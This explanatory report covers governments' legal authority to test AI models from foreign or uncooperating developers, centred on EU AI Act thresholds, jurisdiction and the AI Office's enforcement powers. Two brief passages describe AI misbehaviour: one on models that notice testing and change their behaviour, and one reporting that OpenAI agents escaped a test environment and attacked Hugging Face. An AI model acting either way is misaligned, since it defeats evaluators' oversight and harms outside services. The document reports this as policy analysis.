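# Legal authority for governments to evaluate AI models from foreign or non-cooperating developers

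## What does a government need in order to test a developer's model?

An AI model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Governments care most about dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone who wants to break into a power company's computers or make a pathogen. The three public bodies that matter most here are the European Commission's AI Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks and go into many products, and it has legal powers over the companies that supply them. CAISI and UK AISI rely mainly on voluntary agreements with developers.

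Many developers of powerful AI are outside the jurisdiction of the government that wants to test their models, and some have never agreed to any testing. What officials can learn depends on how much of the model they can access and whether anyone can make an unwilling developer comply.

### What happens in an evaluation

Researchers usually test a system by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. In one example from autumn 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot tested how well its Kimi K3.1 Pro could find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0%, while a similar version trained without Moonshot's risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%. Nobody outside the company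 had verified either figure.

A government could run its own hacking test on the model Moonshot offers to the public, but it could not repeat the comparison with the riskier version, which only Moonshot has.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error: false negatives, where the tester misses a dangerous capability, and false positives, where the tester overestimates the danger. More access and time reduce both, but they don't solve the problem of applying results outside the test. A researcher at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether a result tells you much beyond the test setting. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly notice when they are being tested and change their behavior. Even with full access, a test therefore provides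 evidence about a model but falls well short of a guarantee.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses terms from software testing to describe the access a tester may have. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also inspect and alter the model's inner workings, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Grey-box access covers the partial arrangements in between, such as seeing the probability the model gave to each possible next word. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the developer built and deployed the model.

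At minimum, a tester has the same access as any customer, through the public product or its API, an interface for sending inputs to a model that runs on someone else's computers. Charnock and colleagues list the drawbacks of this access. Safeguards on the public version hide how capable the underlying model is, so it is hard to tell whether the model can't write an attack program or only refuses to. Limits on the number of queries may leave too few results for statistical significance. The model has also already been released, so any harm the test might have warned of may have begun.

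Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone with the hardware can run it. A tester that downloads the weights of such an open-weight model has white-box access to it. The tester can read the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer. It can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a forbidden output, so it can search for weaknesses far more efficiently than by guessing. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples the tester chooses. Casper and colleagues value fine-tuning because it can bring out harmful abilities that don't appear in ordinary use, and any malicious user could do the same with an open-weight model.

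The download leaves out anything the developer adds to the model on its own service, such as filters and tools, and any stronger model the developer has not released. Running the downloaded model can also be expensive. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, which requires a cluster of specialised chips.

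The developer of a closed model can help a tester avoid refusals in two ways. It can supply a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse, or it can switch off the classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues count both as black-box access because the tester still sees only outputs, but both give a much better idea of the upper limit of what the model can do. Developers may hesitate because a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version for a real cyberattack.

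Pre-release access, which can be of any depth, is access before the public can use the model. Only this kind of access can change the decision to release. Evaluators usually get too little time. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a more recent case reported by NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra but got four. Charnock and colleagues judge that with three weeks or less, evaluators can rarely design new tests or re-run failed ones, and tend to find only the obvious problems.

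A government also needs internal documents and logs covering training data, deployment settings, the developer's own test results and its safety measures. Sometimes a developer offers only an assurance. OpenAI, for example, once told METR, an American evaluation nonprofit, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. A developer could instead share full reports and the transcripts of its own attempts to make the model misbehave, which can show whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) also recommends access to governance records and staff interviews, arguing that a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it.

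People who argue that testers should have deeper access to models seem right on the technical point, though some of them work for organisations that carry out evaluations and so have an interest in the answer. A tester with the weights can do everything that a tester limited to queries can do to the same model, and more. Google, also an interested party, claimed while lobbying over the draft EU AI Act in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

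### Ability, permission and compulsion

Saying that a government "has access" to a model can mean that it has the technical ability to test the model, the developer's permission, or the legal power to compel the developer to cooperate. Technical ability requires staff, hardware and some way to reach the model. The developer usually gives permission in a contract. Under a legal power to compel, the developer must provide access or documents on demand or face a penalty.

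A government can have any one of these without the others. An institute with good engineers can test a downloaded model without statutory authority or an agreement with the developer. An agency can have broad statutory power but no staff who could run the test. A voluntary agreement can give an institute excellent access, but only while the developer is content with the terms, and the developer mostly sets those terms. Brundage and colleagues describe bespoke contracts, rarely seen by the public, that let developers substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

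Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate for third-party evaluations would change this. NPR adds that no such law exists. NPR's statement covers only a duty to give private evaluators access, not a government's own power to demand it. EU law gives the AI Office some legal basis for demanding access.

How far a government depends on permission or compulsion varies with the kind of access it wants.

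| Kind of access | Can a government get it without the developer's help? |
|---|---|
| Public product or API | Yes, as a customer, until the developer closes the account |
| Downloaded weights | Yes, once the developer has published them |
| Version without safety filters | Sometimes, by fine-tuning downloaded weights; not for a closed model |
| Pre-release access | No |
| Internal documents and logs | No, beyond what the developer has published |

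A government needs legal power most when it wants to access a model before release, see a developer's internal records, or test a closed model with its safeguards removed. It may hardly need that power to test a published open-weight model.

### Why a law can apply to a company that the state cannot force to obey

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, property and conduct. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* divides it into the authority to make law, the authority to apply it (mostly the work of courts) and the authority to compel compliance (mostly the work of police). International law gives states wide latitude to make laws that cover conduct abroad, but strictly limits their authority to compel compliance there. This difference explains most of the oddities in regulating foreign AI companies.

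To make a law that covers conduct abroad, a state needs only a "genuine connection" to what it regulates. A substantial effect at home is one accepted connection, and competition law is the standard example. The US Supreme Court has held that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, covers foreign conduct that was meant to produce, and did produce, a substantial effect in the United States. When a foreign company offers AI models to a state's own residents, the state has an even stronger basis for a law about those models, because part of the conduct happens at home. Domestic law often sets tighter limits. American courts, for instance, presume that a federal statute does not apply abroad unless Congress has clearly indicated that it does.

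States can mostly enforce their laws only within their own territory. European officials cannot search an office or seize a server in Hangzhou unless China agrees. But a state can act on whatever the company has within its territory, such as a subsidiary, a bank account or customers. *Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2014) describes how states use access to their market as leverage. The EU applied its emissions trading scheme to foreign airlines, but only for aircraft that landed at or left EU airports, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld this in 2011. An airline that never flew to Europe could ignore the scheme. A developer with no European office, assets or revenue is in much the same position, even where the law plainly covers its model. Ryngaert also notes that, in exceptional cases, states settle for "mere symbolic prescription", a law they do not expect to enforce.

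Threatening to order a developer out of the market is probably even less effective when its model has open weights. The Indian Express points out in its report on Moonshot's hacking curbs that once the files have spread, the original developer has less ability to restrict access or update safeguards. An order to leave the market would not recall the copies people already have.

Two states can also have valid claims to jurisdiction over the same company, and customary international law has no rule for which claim takes priority. A developer could in principle face a European demand for documents and a Chinese prohibition on sending them.

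### Seven developers

A weakly tied developer, as the term is used here, has few links to AI safety researchers and takes little or no part in voluntary testing schemes. Such ties probably help evaluators get permission to test a model, and a developer without them has less reason to agree. They are usually discussed as a threat to evaluators' independence, which is a fair worry. METR, for example, has disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with such staff. The strength of a developer's ties is a matter of degree, and nationality alone does not determine it.

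Meta and xAI are American and Mistral is French, so each is domestic to some authorities and foreign to others. All three have published weights: Meta for its Llama models from 2023, xAI for Grok-1 in 2024, and Mistral since its first model in 2023, although it has sold some models only through an API. Those releases do not show whether a tester could download the strongest model that any of the three runs today. Executives of Meta and of SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, signed the White House's voluntary pledge of September 2026, which, NPR reports, includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

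The other four are Chinese. DeepSeek is headquartered in Hangzhou, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. It published the weights of V4.1 Flash on September 10, 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026), under the permissive MIT licence, which allows commercial use (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*).

Alibaba, also in Hangzhou, makes the Qwen models, the most downloaded open-weight family in the world according to *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* in The Straits Times. In November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) notes that this broke with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba has promised smaller versions that anyone can download. Developers decide model by model whether to release weights, and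 a government that had counted on downloading each new Qwen flagship would now need an account with Alibaba or its consent.

Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, released Kimi K3's weights on July 27, 2026 under its own licence. The licence's extra obligations reportedly fall on large commercial users and would not obviously restrict a government laboratory. Moonshot promised to release the weights of K3.1 Pro by November 4, but it is unknown whether it met that date.

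Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is also in Beijing, and its shares trade in Hong Kong, as Global Times' *Z.AI raises $5 billion via share sale, bond issuance* reports. It published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash on August 26, 2026. News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026) reports that the company had first put the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, under the name Ox Alpha, and that it processed about 23 trillion tokens (short chunks of text) in six days before Z.ai acknowledged making it. During those six days, a regulator with questions about the model would have had to guess which company to ask.

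### A scale of reach

Claims that a government "covers" or "oversees" a developer are hard to compare, so it helps to place each one on a scale.

1. The law applies on paper: its terms cover the developer's model, whether or not any official has acted on them.
2. The government has formally asked the developer for information or access.
3. The developer has supplied information or access.
4. The government has tested the model.

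Informal conversations between officials and a company do not count as a formal request. Supplying information or access can mean anything from sharing a few pages of documentation to providing a helpful-only model weeks before release, so it matters what the developer handed over. Developers can also supply either under a voluntary agreement, even when no law requires it.

A government can test a model without any of the earlier steps. Kimi K3 may be an example. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* mentions an independent test by "the UK's Cyber Institute", presumably UK AISI, which found the model's cyber capabilities far behind those of frontier models. The article does not mention whether Moonshot cooperated, but its cooperation was not needed, since anyone could query K3 through Moonshot's API from mid-July and download it from July 27.

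## When does EU law cover a developer based elsewhere?

The EU AI Act, the regulation that gives the AI Office its powers, covers a foreign developer once it supplies a general-purpose model to the European market. The location of the developer's offices, servers and engineers makes no difference. The developer's obligations depend on the computation used to train the model, the model's licence and the date of its first release.

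The Act's definitions are short, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain them with examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that disagrees with them will probably have to argue its case in court.

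### Supplying the European market

Article 2 applies the Act to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign AI systems (finished products such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool) whose output someone uses in the EU, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows in the text as amended in 2026. There is no equivalent rule for models, so if nobody has supplied a model in the EU, on its own or inside a product, its effects there do not obviously bring it within the Act.

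Article 3 defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission lists many ways to do this, including through an API, a cloud service, a mobile app, a chatbot on a website or an upload to a public repository for download in the EU. If a developer uploads its model to someone else's repository, the developer is still the provider, not the repository's operator.

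On this reading, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu place a model on the EU market when they publish weights that Europeans can download. A developer could object that a free download is not a commercial activity, but that would be hard to argue if it also sells access to the same model. Selling Europeans access to a closed model, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, through an API or a cloud service would also bring a developer within the Act.

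The model must also be general-purpose. As a rough test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. A model that passes this test but only transcribes speech is still too narrow. The main language models of all seven developers should qualify easily.

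### When the developer excludes Europe

A developer can fall under the Act even if it supplies its model only to customers outside the EU. Suppose a Chinese developer supplies a model to a customer outside the EU, and the customer builds it into a product that it sells in the EU. The European Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market once the product is on sale there, and the developer is the model's provider.

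A developer based outside the EU escapes EU law only if it has excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", and has also excluded building it into products meant for Europe. If the developer has done this, the firm that brought a product containing the model to Europe becomes the model's provider.

That firm may struggle to do what the law then requires. A European software company that built on excluded weights would have to publish a summary of training data it had probably never seen. The AI Office would gain a provider it could realistically fine, because the company has assets in Europe. But the company might have little to give officials beyond the weights, which they could perhaps have downloaded themselves, and the developer's internal test results would still be in Hangzhou or Beijing.

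The guidelines give no example of a sufficient exclusion. The obvious candidate is a licence clause barring European use, but that may not be enough if Europeans can still download the weights from a public repository. The exclusion rule covers models first supplied outside the EU, while the Commission lists uploading a model for download in the EU as a way of placing it on the market. A developer that also blocked European downloads would have a better case.

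Exclusion doesn't help a developer that seeks European customers. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that Siemens has expanded its partnership with Alibaba Cloud and is building Qwen models into its product lifecycle software. If Alibaba supplies those models to Siemens in the EU, Alibaba is their provider and Siemens is responsible for the software.

A European firm can also become a provider by modifying a model. Under the Commission's test, the modification must use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the threshold would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. To reach it, a firm would have to train the model on roughly five trillion more tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, and the Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present. A firm that crosses the threshold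 takes on duties limited mainly to its own changes, unless the original model carries systemic risk.

### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. It also belongs if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of such models.

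Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. A provider can learn this before training starts, because it has to reserve its computers in advance and can estimate the total compute. The Commission wants the compute figure to two significant digits, with an explanation of how the provider arrived at it.

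The provider can argue in its notification that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. It carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't rely on safeguards, since a model that needs them still poses the risk. A better argument is that the model is less capable than frontier models. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a standard that changes over time, and will consider benchmark scores and how far the model exceeds the threshold. Moonshot could cite the independent test in which Kimi K3's hacking ability was far behind that of frontier models, though a weak result in one field would not be enough on its own.

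The system relies on developers to do the calculation and report it honestly. A weakly tied developer with no European office may do neither.

### Working out the compute

For a language model, a good approximation of training compute is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does for each parameter on each token. Producing a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how to correct it takes about four more.

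The European Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters but sends each token through a small selection of them, about 37 billion. Only these active parameters do any work, so they are the ones to count. This fits the Commission's more general method, which multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

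6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25, six times over it.

The legal total is somewhat higher than the formula's answer because it includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that the developer keeps private, even data the developer later discards. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the training of any older model whose outputs the developer used to teach the new one. For DeepSeek-V3 to reach 10^25, fine-tuning and data generation would have had to take twice as much computation as the main training run, which is very unlikely. The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%, but DeepSeek-V3 falls short of 10^25 by much more than that.

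It is harder to tell whether the newest Chinese models exceed the threshold, because the calculation needs both an active parameter count and a token count. If Kimi K3 uses the same share of its 2.8 trillion parameters as DeepSeek-V3, about 5.5%, then about 154 billion are active and K3 would have crossed the threshold after about 11 trillion tokens, fewer than DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. If the share is only 2%, K3 would have needed about 30 trillion tokens, which is also plausible because the guidelines include small models trained on 36 trillion. K3 is therefore probably above the threshold, though this estimate rests on assumed inputs. It is unknown whether Qwen4-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash are above it.

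Some commentators go by a model's parameter count instead of calculating its training compute. Huxiu equates 10^25 FLOP with roughly 70 billion parameters and concludes that frontier Chinese models of that size or larger carry the full systemic-risk duties. This is wrong, because training compute depends just as much on the amount of training data.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
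|---|---|---|---|
| Small model A in the guidelines | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| Small model C in the guidelines | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Hypothetical dense model | 70 billion | 14.8 trillion | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| Same model, twice the data | 70 billion | 29.6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 |

Model C is about a sixth the size of model A but took more computation to train. Whether the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model exceeds the threshold depends only on how long the developer trains it. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly ten times as many total parameters as that model but is still under the threshold.

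### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, an earlier set of questions and answers, mentions tested capabilities, number of users, scalability and access to tools. Parameter count is also one of the criteria.

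Designation could matter a lot for Chinese developers that get strong results from comparatively little computation. Their models might perform as well as frontier models without triggering the presumption or the duty to notify. The Commission could then designate these models based on test results, including results from tests it ran on downloaded weights.

The Commission can also designate a model whose developer should have notified it and didn't. The duties then apply retroactively from when the model met the condition, and the developer also risks a fine. If the Commission designates a model on the Annex XIII criteria, the duties start when it informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. It is unknown whether the Commission has designated any model so far.

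### What the provider owes, and what open source changes

Articles 53 to 55 set out providers' duties. Every provider must keep technical documentation of the model's architecture, training data, computing resources and energy use, among other things, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give information about the model to firms that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content.

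Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there. The representative is a person or firm with a written mandate to deal with the authorities on the provider's behalf. It must keep the technical documentation available to the AI Office, so officials have someone in the EU to ask, but it can supply only the documents the developer has sent.

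Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must test its model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks the model could pose across the EU. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The AI Office's own power to demand access to a model comes from a separate part of the Act.

An open-source release removes some of these duties, but only below systemic risk.

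| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative, if outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
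| Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

To qualify, the developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that impose extra terms once a product passes a certain number of users. The developer may sell optional services as long as the model stays freely available without them.

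DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash should qualify for the open-source exemption because it has the MIT licence. Kimi K3's eligibility is more doubtful, since Moonshot's own licence reportedly puts extra obligations on large commercial users. If those obligations disqualify K3, Moonshot needs a European representative and full documentation for the model, even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba cannot claim the exemption for Qwen4-Max as long as it does not release the weights.

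The exemption exists because an open release already gives outsiders much of the information the documentation would. But it includes little about where the training data came from, so the copyright policy and the training summary are still required.

This reasoning does not hold for a dangerous model, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. The European Commission therefore notes that a provider may need to assess and reduce systemic risks before an open release, because doing so may be harder afterwards.

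Under the exemption, a Chinese developer with a fully open model below the threshold can comply with the law without having anyone in Europe for the AI Office to contact. Officials can download and test the model, but they would have to write to China to ask how the company built it.

### Models released before August 2025

The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect a year later. Under Article 111, a provider that placed a model on the market before August 2, 2025 has until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission does not expect these providers to retrain old models where that is impossible, or to recover training records where that would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

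DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, so V3 gets the extra time. It is less clear whether later versions do. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. Pre-training is the long first stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. A developer that has kept improving a model it first released in early 2025 could therefore argue that its latest version still has until August 2027. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, would get no extra time unless Moonshot developed it from the same pre-training run as a model that was already on the EU market before August 2025.

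### The dispute over unreleased models

The law is least clear about testing a model before release, which is when governments would most like to test it. When the enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. In October a Commission official took a narrower view, saying, "We will not apply the rules during the testing phase" (quoted in translation from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico). The official added that the Act would apply if a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026.

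The text of the Act strongly supports the narrower view. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models still in research, development or prototyping. Some lawyers mentioned in Punto Informatico's report conclude that the Act covers only models already on the market.

Other provisions are hard to reconcile with a complete exclusion of model development. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends, and Article 55 covers risks that arise from a model's development. The European Commission concluded in its questions and answers that some duties apply during the development of models intended for the market. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the rules cover a model's life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي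 الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The guidelines go further still. They start the life cycle at the start of pre-training and warn providers outside the Code of Practice to expect more requests for access "throughout the entire model lifecycle". Together, these passages come close to what Stan reported, but they are only the Commission's interpretation and cannot override Article 2(8).

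The most defensible reading is probably that a developer has some early duties only if it plans a European release. Even then, an early duty to notify does not prove that the AI Office can test the unfinished model.

The official's exception for escaped models also has a weak point. The Act covers a model only if someone has placed it on the market, and it is a stretch to describe an escape as supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity. Article 2(8) says that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test in which an agent attacks real websites, but losing the exclusion doesn't remove the market requirement. Punto Informatico notes that the official's broad interpretation could set off the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

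The Commission has two other arguments that do not depend on an escape. The first is that a provider may have placed a model on the market if it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service, even if no customer ever sees it. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, exempts some purely internal uses, but not those of models with systemic risk. This argument is stronger against a company that uses the model in Europe than against one that uses it only in Beijing.

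The other argument relies on the Commission's broad view of what counts as one model. If a developer has already released a model in Europe, an unreleased version built from the same pre-training run is legally the same model, and so is already on the market. This might apply to Moonshot's comparison version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the risk-reduction measures, but it is not known whether the company built that version on K3. The argument would not cover a model from a new pre-training run, which is probably the kind governments most want to see before release.

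## How can the EU AI Office demand documents and access to a model?

Once a developer counts as a provider under the EU AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents from it, test its model, and tell it to change the model or take it off the market. If the provider refuses, the European Commission can fine it. Some of the articles on these powers mention the AI Office and others mention the Commission, but under a definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, every reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission.

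| Power | When the AI Office can use it | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | To assess compliance, or when the scientific panel asks | Supply documents and answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the answers were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | Give access to the model |
| Requested measures (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" | Correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
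| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach | Pay up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The AI Office can evaluate a systemic-risk model without first requesting documents, and Article 93 does not require an evaluation before the Commission restricts a model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the first three powers as designed to escalate in sequence, but the Act does not strictly require that order.

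The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's preferred first step, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Commissioner Virkkunen said in November 2026 that the first formal actions are always requests for information, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Dialogue requires a willing developer, so the AI Office may have to begin with a formal request if the developer has only weak ties to the EU.

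### Requests for information

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, as amended in July 2026, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information needed to assess whether it complies with the Act. That could include records of training compute, the results of the developer's own hacking tests or its plans for protecting the weights. Because the request has to relate to compliance, the Commission has much stronger grounds to request hacking test results from the provider of a systemic-risk model, who must assess such risks, than from the provider of a smaller model.

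A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no minimum or maximum deadline. The provider or its authorised representative must answer. A lawyer can answer for the provider, but the provider remains fully responsible for any errors.

Outsiders can also prompt a request for information. Companies that build a model into their own products can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. If Alibaba gave Siemens too little information about a Qwen model, for example, Siemens could complain, and the AI Office could send Alibaba a request. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs.

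It is less clear what happens if a provider ignores a request. The AI Office titled its first requests, in August 2026, "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Under the part of the Act on AI systems, a company can decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is incorrect or misleading, according to Mondaq. A request by formal decision is stricter.

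Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any Article 91 request. On the text alone, a provider can therefore be fined for ignoring a simple request about its model. The provider could still argue that it took the heading to mean an answer was optional. The Commission could avoid the argument by repeating the request as a formal decision.

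Articles 91 to 93 do not allow officials to search a provider's offices or interview its staff about a model. According to Mondaq, the AI Office has both powers over some AI systems, including those built by the developer of the underlying model. DeepSeek's own chatbot is probably such a system, but officials could normally use these powers only at premises in the EU.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

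According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a point of contact at the provider. Even finding that contact could take some work if the company has no European representative.

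The panel can use information it gathered on its own initiative. For example, a member could download Kimi K3's weights, find that the model is better at hacking than previously thought, and present the result to the panel.

After an alert, the AI Office informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may then use its powers to look into the matter. The Act's preamble has slightly stronger wording, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, in which alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But a recital only helps to interpret the articles, and Article 90 lets the Commission decide whether to act.

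The European Commission has recruited 60 experts to the panel for renewable 24-month terms, with no more than three from any country. Most work in universities. Their fields include capability testing, cyberattack risks and measuring compute, so they could advise on how dangerous a model is and whether it has passed 10^25 FLOP. The panel can also help without issuing an alert. In autumn 2026, it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It is unknown whether the panel has issued any alerts.

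### The two grounds for an evaluation

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, but it does not need the Board's consent. It also needs one of the two grounds in the European Commission's *Article 92*:

- Ground (a): to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- Ground (b): to investigate systemic risks at EU level from general-purpose models with systemic risk.

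Ground (a) covers any general-purpose model, but the AI Office must ask for information first. A provider can't block an evaluation by ignoring the request, because the AI Office would then have insufficient information. A vague or evasive answer would probably have the same effect.

Under ground (b), the AI Office can start with the evaluation. The Act allows this "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel, so the AI Office can also act on a news report, an incident or its own suspicions. Christoph presents an alert as the trigger, but the Act does not require one.

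Ground (b) covers only systemic-risk models because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A model less capable than the most advanced ones can do serious harm, but that harm is not legally a systemic risk unless the Commission has designated the model.

This leaves a gap below the threshold. If researchers reported that a fully open model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP gives useful help with making a pathogen, the AI Office couldn't use ground (b), because the model doesn't carry systemic risk. Ground (a) doesn't obviously help either. The provider's main duties are to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training content, and a biology test provides no evidence about either.

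The obvious solution is to designate the model first, which makes ground (b) available. Tests on downloaded weights can provide the evidence for designation, and they don't require powers under Article 92. If the model is closed, the AI Office can test it as a customer or request the developer's own test results.

The AI Office could also make a more ambitious argument, that it must test a model to find out whether the provider has broken its duty to notify the Commission about a model with high-impact capabilities. This would fit the wording of ground (a). A developer would probably reply that this reading turns a power to check compliance into a power to test anything. No court has yet ruled on the point.

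### What access the Commission can demand

Under Article 92, the Commission can request access to a model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give its reasons, set a deadline and state the fines for refusal. Before the request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

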